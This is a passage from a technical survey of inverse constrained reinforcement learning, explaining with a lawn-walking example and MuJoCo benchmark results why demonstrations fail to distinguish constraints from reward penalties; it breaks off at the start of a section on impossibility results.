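# Telling constraints apart from rewards in observed behavior

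## Why one set of demonstrations supports several explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that infers goals from behavior. An algorithm receives recordings of an agent doing a task well and searches for a reward (a numerical score for each action) under which that behavior would have been the best available. Related work, most of it published since 2018, searches instead for constraints, the things the agent was not allowed to do. For example, drivers keep a distance from the next car that depends on speed, traffic and weather, and the rule they follow is hard to write down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to motivate learning such rules from recorded behavior. The literature calls the observed agent the expert, whether it is a person, a controller or a trained program,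 and calls the recordings demonstrations.

A rule against doing something, a dislike of doing it, and the lack of any reason to do it can all lead to exactly the same behavior.

### A walk around a lawn

An expert wants to get from a gate to a door, and each step has a reward of -1. The expert takes the path around the lawn, which is 5 steps, even though walking straight across is only 2.

The expert may take the detour because the lawn is forbidden, or because they dislike walking on grass. We can model the dislike as a penalty $p$ subtracted from the reward for crossing. The total penalty is then $2 + p$ for crossing and 5 for the detour, so the expert takes the detour if $p$ is above 3 (and is indifferent if it is exactly 3). If crossing took 7 steps, say because of a pond, the expert would take the 5-step detour even if the lawn were allowed and they didn't mind grass, so we would learn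 nothing about the lawn from the detour.

Avoidance is evidence of a constraint only when the expert gives up reward by avoiding something. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges, the shorter of which has a lion on it. The expert takes the longer bridge despite a reward for arriving quickly, so a learner can conclude that the shorter one should be avoided without knowing about the lion. People who build test problems for these methods have to design them so that breaking the constraint would earn more reward. In one task from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022), a pendulum earns more reward on its left side, but the constraint bars it from going too far left.

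Refusing a shortcut gives only a lower bound on the penalty for taking it. If an expert refuses a shortcut that would save $g$ steps, the penalty $p$ is at least $g$. Refusals of shortcuts worth 3, 8 and 15 steps put $p$ at 15 or more, and a refusal worth 50 would put it at 50 or more, but no refusal gives an upper bound. A prohibition acts like an infinite penalty, so it fits any list of refusals. Avoidance cannot prove a prohibition, though, because a finite penalty larger than the largest refused saving fits the list just as well. Only a crossing gives an upper bound. If an expert once crosses the lawn to save 12 steps, and the crossing was not a slip, then $p$ is at most 12 and a strict prohibition is ruled out. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) does not allow for slips, so its method can learn a constraint only if every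 demonstration respects it.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the general form of this asymmetry in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the expert afterwards, and $V(s)$ is the expert's expected total reward from $s$ onward. A correction to a known reward explains the expert's behavior exactly when, under the corrected reward, $Q = V$ for every action the expert takes and $Q \le V$ for every action the expert never takes. An untaken action therefore contributes only an inequality. At the gate, $Q$ for crossing is $-2-p$ and $V$ is $-5$, so the inequality is $-2-p \le -5$, which again gives $p \ge 3$.

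The refusal also doesn't show which part of the short route the expert is avoiding. If the route runs over grass and then through a flower bed, the detour implies only that something along it is off limits or unpleasant. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), an early paper on the subject, describes an algorithm that works from this kind of partial information. The algorithm generates routes that respect all the known limits and score better on the expert's objective than the demonstrated ones, and it treats each of them as unsafe. It then solves for an unsafe region that touches all of these routes and none of the demonstrated ones, though several regions will usually fit.

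The explanations can lead to different behavior when the task changes. Suppose the next errand leads to a different door, and crossing the lawn now saves 20 steps. If the lawn is forbidden, the walker should still go around it. If crossing instead carries a penalty, the walker should cross when the penalty is 4 but go around when it is 25. The old detour shows only that any penalty is more than 3, so a learner that settles on 4 will cross a lawn that may have been forbidden all along. The survey by Liu and colleagues has nearly the same example, in which an expert declines a path worth 10 in favor of one worth 9. A penalty slightly above 1 explains the choice, but with that penalty, a modest drop in the value of the safe path makes the other path the better choice.

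### The forward problem

The standard model for such choices is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward,

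$$G_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

In the lawn example, the states are the gate, the grass, four points along the path, and the door. The reward is $-1$ per step, and $\gamma$ can be 1 because the walk ends at the door.

It often helps to describe a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big]$$

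counts how often, with discounting, a policy visits each pair of state and action. As Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, note in their setup, the total reward is then a weighted sum, $G_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. Someone who crosses the lawn with probability $x$ has occupancy $x$ on each of the 2 crossing steps and $1-x$ on each of the 5 path steps, which gives a total of $-2x - 5(1-x) = -5 + 3x$. Rewards are linear in the occupancy measure, and so are costs. Much of the theory rests on that one fact.

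A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions $c_i$, each with a budget $b_i$, the largest expected total cost allowed:

$$\max_\pi\; G_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G_{c_i}(\pi) \le b_i \text{ for every } i.$$

Let stepping onto the grass cost 1 and everything else cost 0. The expected cost of a walk is then $x$, and the problem is to maximize $-5+3x$ subject to $x \le b$. A budget of zero is a hard constraint because costs are never negative, so their expected total can be zero only if the agent never incurs any. A positive budget is a soft constraint. With $b = 0.1$, the best policy crosses on one walk in ten. Some papers write the hard case differently. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), for example, requires $c(s_t,a_t) \le 0$ at every moment with probability one.

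Soft constraints make a crossing harder to interpret. One crossing rules out a budget of zero, and if a penalty drives the expert, that penalty can be no larger than what the crossing saved. But a budget of one crossing in ten would also allow it, however much or little it saved.

One can also drop the constraint and charge for the cost instead, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi\; G_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(G_c(\pi) - b\big).$$

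The Lagrange multiplier is the weight at which this penalized problem matches the constrained one. On the lawn the objective becomes $-5 + 3x - \lambda(x-b)$. With $\lambda$ below 3 the best policy always crosses, with $\lambda$ above 3 it never does, and at 3 every crossing rate is equally good. Any weight above 3 therefore reproduces the behavior under a budget of zero. For a budget of one in ten the multiplier is exactly 3, but at that weight the penalized problem does not favor one in ten over any other rate. The multiplier also depends on the task. On the errand where crossing saves 20 steps, the threshold moves from 3 to 20, although the rule about the lawn has not changed.

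### The inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the expert's policy $\pi_E$ and looks for a reward $r$ that makes it optimal, $\pi_E \in \arg\max_\pi G_r(\pi)$. Many rewards always satisfy this condition. Scobee and Sastry note that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. A step penalty of 1 with a grass penalty of 4 explains the walk around the lawn, but so does a grass penalty of 400 or a reward for walking on gravel.

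Some of the surplus is harmless. Give each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\eta(s)$ and replace the reward by

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \eta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\eta(s')\big].$$

This is potential shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged under the given transition probabilities. Suppose $\eta$ is 4 on the grass and 0 elsewhere. Stepping onto the lawn now subtracts 4 from the reward, which looks just like a penalty, but stepping off adds 4, so every route from gate to door has the same total as before. The optimal policy can change if the transition probabilities do. If the lawn turns boggy, so that half of all attempts to step off fail, and the agent receives the 4 for each attempt, getting stuck on the grass increases its total shaped reward.

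Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) takes the reward as given and asks for the constraint. For a known $r$ and budget $b$ it seeks a cost $c$ such that

$$\pi_E \in \arg\max_\pi \{\,G_r(\pi) : G_c(\pi) \le b\,\}.$$

Some papers use the term "inverse constraint learning" instead, such as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which contrasts it with IRL in the same terms. Most algorithms alternate between two steps. They first compute the best policy under the constraints found so far, and then forbid something that this policy does and the expert does not. In the lawn example, the first round produces a policy that walks across the grass. The expert never does this, so the algorithm forbids walking on the grass. The second round produces the detour, which matches the expert's behavior, so the algorithm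 stops.

A constraint that forbids every step the expert did not take explains the walk as well as a smaller one does, so most methods prefer the smallest constraint that explains it. Yue and colleagues state that an untaken action must carry a cost if it would have earned more than the expert's own choice. Crossing in 2 steps beats the detour by 3, so crossing must violate a constraint, unless the expert was not acting optimally.

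Experts are rarely perfect optimizers, and the ties noted above are a nuisance. Entropy regularization deals with both. It adds to the reward a bonus for random action choice, $\beta$ times the entropy $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which makes the optimal policy unique and gives every available action some probability. If the only real choice is the one at the gate, and $\beta = 1$, an expert with grass penalty $p$ crosses with probability

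$$x = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,p-3}}.$$

The lower-bound argument survives in a softened form. For several penalties, the formula gives these chances of seeing no crossing at all:

| Explanation | Chance of crossing on one walk | No crossing in 10 walks | No crossing in 1,000 walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 4 | 27% | 4% | practically never |
| Penalty of 6 | 5% | 62% | practically never |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.09% | 99% | 40% |
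| Lawn forbidden | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Ten detours make a penalty of 4 look unlikely, but they barely distinguish a penalty of 10 from a prohibition, and even a thousand would not be conclusive. As long as the record contains only detours, each new one raises the best estimate of the penalty.

If we knew the expert's crossing probability exactly, we could distinguish a prohibition from any finite penalty, because only a prohibition makes that probability exactly zero. A soft constraint, however, can produce exactly the same behavior as a finite penalty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with a strictly convex regularizer, such as entropy, a CMDP has the same solution as an unconstrained MDP with reward $r - \lambda^* c$, where $\lambda^*$ is the multiplier. Their theorem also assumes Slater's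 condition, roughly that some policy meets the budget with room to spare. On the lawn, a budget of one crossing in ten gives $\lambda^* = 3 + \ln 9$, or about 5.2, so an expert with that budget behaves identically to an expert with that penalty. On the errand where crossing saves 20 steps, the expert with the budget still crosses on one walk in ten, while the expert with the penalty crosses almost every time.

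A reward or constraint is identifiable if the expert's exact behavior determines it, up to a stated set of harmless changes. For IRL with entropy regularization and no constraints, these changes are now well understood. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends earlier results for finite problems to general state and action spaces. It shows that, with the starting distribution and transition probabilities fixed, the reward is identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes on state-action pairs that the expert never visits. The second exception is a concern for learning about forbidden places, because the expert's behavior does not determine the reward in places the expert never enters.

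### Three different aims

Whether this ambiguity is a problem depends on what the demonstrations are used for, and that varies across papers in this area.

The easiest aim is to reproduce the behavior. Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that when the reward is a weighted sum of features (here, steps taken and times on the grass), matching the expert's expected totals of those features is enough. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, adds that this does not determine the weights. A learner that takes 5 steps and never touches the grass succeeds, whatever it has concluded about the grass.

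Identifying a constraint requires knowing exactly what is forbidden, for example that the lawn is off limits but the flower bed next to it is not. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* argues that in safety-critical settings an explicit unsafe region is more useful and easier to interpret than a soft penalty in its place. An engineer can check a map of forbidden places more easily than a penalty weight of 5.2 on grass.

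Another aim is to stay safe in a new setting. Transfer means applying what was learned to a task with a new reward or new dynamics (new transition probabilities). Safe transfer does not always require naming the constraint first. A learner on the 20-step errand can refuse to cross the lawn because nobody has shown that crossing is safe. If the lawn turns out to be merely unpleasant, the refusal wastes up to 20 steps but harms no one. A learner that uses a penalty of 4, however, can reproduce the old walk perfectly but fail the new errand. So doing well by one of these standards does not imply doing well by the others, and a good imitation score in particular is weak evidence that a method has found the rule.

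### Why most work assumes a known reward

ICRL infers the constraint by assuming the reward is known. This is a large assumption, and the main reason for it is ambiguity. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that different combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same demonstrations, so the field assumes an observable reward to make the constraint recoverable. In the lawn example, the bound $p \ge 3$ depends on knowing that each step reduces the reward by 1. If each step reduces it by 2, the same detour implies a penalty of at least 6. If the expert enjoys walking, we can't infer any penalty from the detour.

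There is also a practical argument. Anwar and colleagues observe that most tasks have the form "do this while not doing these other things", and that the first half is usually easy to write as a simple reward. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* offers some support from experiments with small robot cars, where the known goal was to drive fast and the unknown rule was to keep to the right-hand lane. In simulation, a learner that had to infer the whole reward from demonstrations stayed in its lane but mostly failed to make progress. A learner that started from the speed reward and inferred only the lane rule drove well, and on the larger track it spent nearly twice as much time in the correct lane as one trained on speed alone. It still left the lane more often than the learner that hardly moved. This is weak evidence, since it covers one task with three training runs per method.

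When no simple reward is available, Scobee and Sastry suggest learning one from behavior recorded before the constraint existed. They recorded people walking through an empty space, fitted a reward to those walks, and then used later walks to detect a new obstacle. In the lawn example, this would mean watching people before the sign went up.

Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) still assume the reward is known in their main formulation and cover the case of an unknown reward in an appendix. Lindner and colleagues do not need known rewards, but they need several demonstrations that share the same constraints.

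### Four positions

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this ambiguity. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) argues that a learned constraint amounts to a penalty, so ordinary IRL can find it. Lindner and colleagues hold that a constraint is a different kind of object, because in some CMDPs no reward guarantees safe behavior. They add that a learner can stay safe without identifying the constraint, by keeping to mixtures of policies it has already seen to be safe. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) argues that one task leaves the constraint badly underdetermined, but demonstrations from many tasks that share the constraint narrow it down.

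## The view that learning a constraint is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning

Hugessen and colleagues argued in 2024 that if a constraint and a suitable penalty lead to the same behavior, an algorithm that searches for penalties should find whatever an algorithm that searches for constraints would find. Most ICRL methods solve a constrained problem every time they revise their estimate of the constraint. Hugessen and colleagues consider this unnecessarily complicated and instead use ordinary IRL to learn a correction to the known reward. This is close to how researchers already saw the field. Anwar and colleagues, whose method is the usual baseline, linked constraint inference to preference learning and described preferences as constraints that an expert imposes on itself.

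### Why a constraint behaves like a penalty

The argument starts from the theorem on regularized CMDPs by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023). Let $\Omega(\pi)$ be the expected total of the regularizer, which for entropy regularization is $-\beta$ times the expected total entropy. If the regularizer is strictly convex and Slater's condition holds, then for some finite multiplier $\lambda^* \ge 0$

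$$\arg\max_{\pi:\;G_c(\pi)\le b}\big[G_r(\pi)-\Omega(\pi)\big]\;=\;\arg\max_{\pi}\big[G_{r-\lambda^*c}(\pi)-\Omega(\pi)\big].$$

In the proof, Slater's condition gives strong duality, so the constrained problem and the penalized problem have the same best value at $\lambda^*$ (once the constant $\lambda^* b$ is added back). The constrained optimum therefore also maximizes the penalized objective. Strict convexity ensures that this maximizer is unique. Uniqueness requires the regularizer to be strictly convex in the occupancy measure, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that any strictly convex regularizer on the policy has this property.

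Without a regularizer, only the first step holds. The constrained optimum is one solution of the penalized problem, but there may be many others, as on the lawn with a budget of one crossing in ten. Entropy regularization removes these ties. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, with $\beta = 1$, an agent in a single state chooses between action A, with reward 0, and action B, with reward 2, and may choose B at most three quarters of the time. The agent would choose B 88% of the time without the rule and chooses it 75% of the time with the rule. If a penalty of about 0.9 on B replaces the rule, choosing B 75% of the time is the only optimum.

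Much of the ICRL literature assumes hard constraints, but Slater's condition excludes them because costs are never negative, so no policy can have a cost strictly below a budget of zero. On the lawn with $\beta = 1$, a budget of $b$ crossings per walk requires a multiplier of $3 + \ln\frac{1-b}{b}$. This is 5.2 for one crossing in ten walks, 7.6 for one in a hundred and 9.9 for one in a thousand. The multiplier grows without limit as $b$ goes to zero, so no finite penalty exactly matches a prohibition. In a finite MDP without a regularizer, a large enough penalty reproduces a hard constraint exactly, as long as some policy satisfies the constraint. Entropy therefore makes the match exact for soft constraints but prevents an exact match for hard ones.

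The learner's reward class must also be able to express the penalty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid of 36 cells, where the expert could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two restricted rectangles. They gave IRL the expert's exact occupancy measure but not the restrictions. When the learned reward could vary only on the 20 boundary cells, the total difference between the learner's and the expert's occupancy was 0.095. When it could vary on all 36 cells, the difference was 0.0093. The larger class contains the right penalized reward, so the remaining error probably comes from the optimization. A version of IRL that included the constraints had errors below 0.00001 with either class.

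### The three-level game

Kim and colleagues gave the formulation that Hugessen and colleagues simplify. They look for a policy that earns as much reward as possible while costing no more than the expert, whichever cost in a class $\mathcal{C}$ turns out to be the true one:

$$\min_\pi\; G_r(\pi_E)-G_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\big[G_c(\pi)-G_c(\pi_E)\big]\le 0.$$

The expert's own cost takes the place of a budget here, so nobody has to know the budget in advance. Adding a multiplier for the constraint and reordering gives a problem with three levels:

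$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_\pi\;\big[G_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E)-G_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)\big].$$

The innermost level uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward $r - \lambda c$. The middle level adjusts $\lambda$, raising it when the policy's cost exceeds the expert's and lowering it, but never below zero, when the policy's cost is smaller. The outermost level looks for the cost function $c$ that best separates the learner from the expert. The inner two levels together form a full constrained reinforcement learning problem, which the algorithm must solve again for each new cost function.

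The constrained inner loop takes a lot of computation, which Kim and colleagues list among their method's limitations, and it can be unstable. They report that with the plain multiplier update, training tends to oscillate and to violate the constraint along the way. They therefore add damping terms from control engineering to the update, and start each round by training the policy to copy the demonstrations directly. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues uses a similar inner loop, in which the multiplier has its own update step.

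On the lawn we can solve the game by hand. Let the candidate costs be $w$ per crossing, for any $w \ge 0$. The expert never crosses and gets $-5$. A learner that crosses with probability $x$ gets $-5 + 3x - \lambda w x$, so the quantity in brackets is

$$(\lambda w-3)\,x.$$

If $\lambda w$ is below 3, the learner does best by always crossing, and the value is $\lambda w - 3$, which is negative. If $\lambda w$ is 3 or more, the value is 0, the highest it can be. The value depends only on the product $\lambda w$, so a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 4 has the same effect as a cost of 4 with a multiplier of 1.

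### Absorbing the multiplier

The theorem by Hugessen and colleagues generalizes this observation. Suppose that $\mathcal{C}$ is a convex cone, which means that any sum or positive multiple of costs in the class is also in the class. Then the three-level game has the same value as this two-level game:

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\;\min_\pi\;\big[G_{r-c}(\pi_E)-G_{r-c}(\pi)\big].$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ in the three-level game gives the two-level game, so the three-level value is at least as high. Conversely, take any cost $c$ and multiplier $\lambda$ from the three-level game. The scaled cost $\lambda c$ is also in the class, so choosing it in the two-level game gives the same value. This proof uses only the closure under scaling, so it doesn't require Slater's condition or a regularizer.

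Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning needs a multiplier because the cost function is fixed in advance and the algorithm has to learn how heavily to weigh it. In the inverse problem, the algorithm learns the cost function, so it can learn the scale as part of that function.

An earlier ICRL method, from *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), had already come close to this. It keeps the known reward and requires the learner's feature totals to match the expert's to within a budget. To solve this problem, it replaces the requirement with a penalty on the features, using weights that cannot be negative. Such weighted sums form a cone if the weights have no upper limit, so the method already learns a penalty.

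The theorem's second part connects the result to IRL as usually written, where the policy is on the outside and the reward on the inside:

$$\min_\pi\;\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\big[G_f(\pi_E)-G_f(\pi)\big].$$

The assumptions here are stronger. The set of policies must be compact (in a finite problem, closed and bounded), and rewards and costs must both come from the class $\mathcal{F}$ of all functions $f(s,a) = w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features with values between 0 and 1 and $w$ is any vector of weights. The total $G_f(\pi)$ is then $w\cdot\psi(\pi)$, where $\psi(\pi)$ lists the policy's expected feature totals. The payoff is linear in the weights and linear in the feature totals. By Sion's minimax theorem, the order of minimization and maximization does not matter for such a payoff if one of the two sets is convex and compact. The attainable feature totals form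 such a set when every policy of a finite MDP is available. Swapping the order turns the IRL problem into the two-level game, which is equivalent to ICRL by the first part.

This second part is limited evidence about constraints, because the weights in $w$ can have any size and either sign. If the learner's feature totals differ from the expert's at all, some choice of weights makes the gap arbitrarily large, so the learner must match the totals exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make the same point about IRL with an unrestricted reward. The known reward also drops out of the problem, because subtracting $r$ from every function in $\mathcal{F}$ gives back $\mathcal{F}$. And because weights can be negative, a "cost" in this class may be a bonus for walking on gravel, which is not a constraint.

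The proof of the second part also compares only the values of the games, which is not enough to identify a sensible cost. On the lawn with $\lambda = 1$, once the learner stops crossing, the payoff $(w-3)x$ is zero for every $w$, including $w = 0$. But the cost explains the detour only if it makes the detour the learner's best choice, which requires $w \ge 3$. A solution therefore has to be defined as an equilibrium, where neither the policy nor the cost can be improved given the other. The first part, which allows costs restricted to positive values, better supports the claim that the multiplier is redundant.

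### Costs that cannot be scaled up

Many ICRL methods violate the scaling assumption because they represent the constraint with a classifier. Anwar and colleagues train a network to output $\phi(s,a)$, the probability that an action is allowed (this $\phi$ is unrelated to the features above). *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how to turn this into a cost, $1 - \phi(s,a)$, with a budget of zero. This cost can never exceed 1. On the lawn, a penalty of at most 1 for crossing cannot offset the 3 steps that crossing saves, so in the two-level game the learner always crosses and the value stays at $-2$. The three-level game avoids this problem because a multiplier of 3 or more can make the penalty large enough. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* gives the same reason for not passing the network's output through a bounded function such as a sigmoid.

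The difficulty comes from the formula $1-\phi$ and does not affect every classifier. The survey by Liu and colleagues also lists the cost $-\log\phi$, which grows without limit as $\phi$ approaches zero. Doubling this cost is the same as squaring $\phi$, which leaves it between 0 and 1. A sufficiently flexible class of classifiers would therefore satisfy the assumption with this cost.

Closure under scaling also conflicts with the guarantees for the original game. Kim and colleagues assume that the class of costs is convex and compact, with costs between $-1$ and 1. They then prove that one of the costs found during training leads to a policy that earns at least as much as the expert and whose excess true cost is at most $\bar\epsilon T$. Here $T$ is the length of the task and $\bar\epsilon$ is the average regret, which measures how much worse the chosen costs separate the learner from the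 expert than the best single cost in hindsight. With suitable updates, the average regret goes to zero. Unless it contains only the zero cost, a class closed under scaling contains arbitrarily large costs, so it is not compact and the guarantee does not apply.

Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and reply that such guarantees usually don't cover large neural networks anyway. That is a fair description of practice, but the simpler method still gives up a safety bound that the original had, at least in theory.

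One compromise is to cap the cost at a high value. On the lawn, the costs from 0 to 10 form a compact class that includes the required cost of 3. But the cap has to be at least as large as the necessary penalty, which depends on the task. On the errand where crossing saves 20 steps, a cap of 10 would be too low. Raising the cap to be safe loosens the regret bound, because the possible loss in each round grows with the cap.

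The simplest version of the method by Hugessen and colleagues makes this compromise by clipping the learned cost to between 0 and 20, which technically breaks the theorem's assumption. It also rescales the rewards so that the costs it needs should stay within that range. Another version drops the clipping and ends the network with a leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones toward zero. Scaling its input by a positive number scales its output by the same factor, so the assumption holds again, although slightly negative costs become possible. To keep the costs from growing too large, this version also penalizes the squared cost on the expert's data, where the cost should be zero.

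### Does it work as well in practice?

Hugessen and colleagues tested both versions on the five MuJoCo tasks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and the tasks use a simulated ant, half cheetah, two-legged walker, swimmer and inverted pendulum. In most of them, the constraint limits the body's horizontal position. Each variant trained for 5 million steps with each of five random seeds, and the comparison uses the last 50 test episodes.

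The feasible reward is the reward earned in an episode up to the first violation, and the violation rate is the share of episodes with at least one violation. Both measures are needed because an agent that hardly moves may never violate a constraint, while a reckless one can earn a lot of reward before violating one.

The main baseline, MECL, is the benchmark's implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method, which has a constrained inner loop. The other, GACL, is an older IRL-style method without a multiplier. It adapts GAIL, which trains a classifier to tell the learner from the expert, by adding the logarithm of the classifier's output to the reward. IRL-Base is the version with clipping. IRL-Plus replaces the clipping with the leaky ReLU and the squared-cost term. During training, it also estimates future reward and future cost with separate networks, called critics, and periodically resets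 the last layer of a network so that it can adapt as the learned cost changes.

The paper summarizes results across the five tasks using the mean, the median, the interquartile mean and the average shortfall from a target.

| Comparison | Feasible reward | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| IRL-Base against MECL | Generally higher, not always significantly | Significantly lower on three of four statistics |
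| IRL-Plus against MECL | Significantly higher on all four | Significantly lower on three of four |
| IRL-Base against GACL | No significant difference | Generally lower |
| IRL-Plus against GACL | Significantly higher, except on the median | Significantly lower, except on the median |

Removing the multiplier did not hurt performance on these tasks, as it should have if the multiplier were important. The results for individual tasks are noisier. In three of the five, at least one IRL variant earned clearly more feasible reward than MECL at a comparable violation rate. In the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped on both measures. Picking the best of five variants for each task also favors IRL somewhat.

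In ablations that added the changes one at a time, most of the improvement over IRL-Base came from replacing the clipping. This raised the feasible reward significantly on three of the four statistics, with a small and insignificant rise in violations, and the effect was largest for the walker. Separate critics alone slightly lowered the feasible reward, and resets alone slightly raised the violation rate, but combining the two helped a little. In the combined version, Hugessen and colleagues reset only the cost critic, so the network that estimates the unchanging reward kept what it had learned.

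Lagrangian methods normally include separate critics, so an earlier advantage of ICRL over IRL might have come from the critics but been attributed to the multiplier. The ablation supports this only weakly, since separate critics helped only when combined with resets.

Liu and colleagues also reported that the constrained inner loop coped better with imperfect demonstrations than the IRL baseline in their benchmark. Hugessen and colleagues repeated this test on the half cheetah, with data in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories broke the constraint. GACL earned no feasible reward at any level. IRL-Plus earned more than MECL at all three, but the difference was significant only at 20%, and both had violation rates near zero. Imitation alone cannot explain those low rates, because a learner that copied the data exactly would have broken the constraint about as often as the demonstrations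 did. Still, the result removes one reason to prefer the constrained loop.

The largest weakness of the comparison is that the methods use different base algorithms. The new variants train their policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience, while MECL uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which mostly learns from fresh experience. Some of the gain may therefore be unrelated to the multiplier. Hugessen and colleagues tried to settle this by building a version of MECL on SAC. They ran six combinations of learning rates for 3 million steps each, and none worked well across all five tasks. This could mean that the multiplier makes training harder, which would support their view, or that their version lacked some necessary detail. They note that they left out stabilizing techniques used by Kim and colleagues, such as training partly by direct copying.

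They conclude that IRL can compete with ICRL, but that its results vary a great deal between runs and they cannot call it better in all cases. The evidence supports about that much. IRL does seem easier to set up, since they tuned only a learning rate for each task, choosing between two values, whereas earlier ICRL methods needed many task-specific settings. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* later put the policy from the best simulated run on a real robot car without special adaptation. The car made a few successful turns around the track.

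### Work since 2024

Later papers have not settled on the simpler formulation. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, from October 2025, still trains a classifier as the constraint and solves a constrained problem in the inner loop. Hugessen and colleagues hoped the link to IRL would make it easy to learn constraints from recorded data alone, using existing offline methods, but their experiments did not test this. Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) cite the method of Hugessen and colleagues among those that need online exploration, which can be costly or unsafe when the constraint is unknown. Removing the multiplier does not help with that problem, because the learner still has to try out policies under a partly learned cost function.

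Zhang and colleagues avoid the exploration by fitting a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations. They use the model to generate higher-reward alternatives near the demonstrations, and treat these alternatives as probable violations. They also keep a separate multiplier and cap it to make training more stable. This is some evidence that separating the cost from the multiplier can help numerically even where it is mathematically redundant.

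Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, argue against putting everything into one reward, because a reward that accurately reproduces an expert's behavior can become very complicated and small changes can break it. They prefer a simple reward together with a set of strictly forbidden states. Their algorithm sorts demonstrations into groups with different preferences, fits a reward to each group, and forbids a state when doing so makes the combined demonstrations from all groups more likely. They tested it on a small grid with 20 demonstrations, half from an expert that liked grass and half from one that liked rocks, with water off limits to both.

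This objection applies more to IRL from scratch than to the method of Hugessen and colleagues, which leaves the known reward unchanged, stores the learned cost as a separate function, and combines the two only while training the policy. But when the reward is unknown, IRL returns only the combination $r - \lambda c$, and the theorem gives no way to divide it into a goal and a constraint. The equivalence therefore assumes a known reward, as most ICRL does.

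### How far the equivalence reaches

The case for this view is strong when the goal is to reproduce the expert's behavior on the same task. The two games have the same value when costs can be scaled freely, and the experiments found no loss from using the simpler one. A researcher who only wants a policy that earns reward while behaving as safely as the expert has little reason to solve a constrained problem in every round. Yue and colleagues have since compared how many samples the two approaches need, which is a separate question from whether their solutions agree.

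The theorem implies that the two approaches identify the constraint equally well. Every solution of the two-level game also solves the three-level game with a multiplier of 1, and every solution of the three-level game, once scaled, solves the two-level game. The unknown scale doesn't matter on the original task, because the budget is the expert's own cost, so doubling the cost also doubles the budget. But in the lawn example, any cost of 3 or more per crossing solves both games, whether the expert is forbidden to cross, strongly dislikes crossing or mildly dislikes it, so a constrained inner loop can't distinguish these cases any better than IRL can.

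The theorem holds the reward, the dynamics and the expert fixed, so it does not address safety in a new setting. Hugessen and colleagues argue that the learned cost can still serve as a constraint on a new task, with a new multiplier. In their survey, Liu and colleagues doubt that it would generalize as well as a learned constraint. The MuJoCo experiments cannot resolve this disagreement, because every policy was tested on the task its demonstrations came from.

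## The view that no reward can stand in for a constraint

In 2023, Lindner and colleagues proved two impossibility results about using inverse reinforcement learning to learn from a constrained expert. Both hold even if the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. In some constrained Markov decision processes, every reward that explains the expert's behavior also makes some unsafe policy optimal (Proposition 1). When two tasks share a constraint, there may be no single penalty that explains the expert's behavior on both, even if the learner knows both rewards (Proposition 2).

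### One state and two actions

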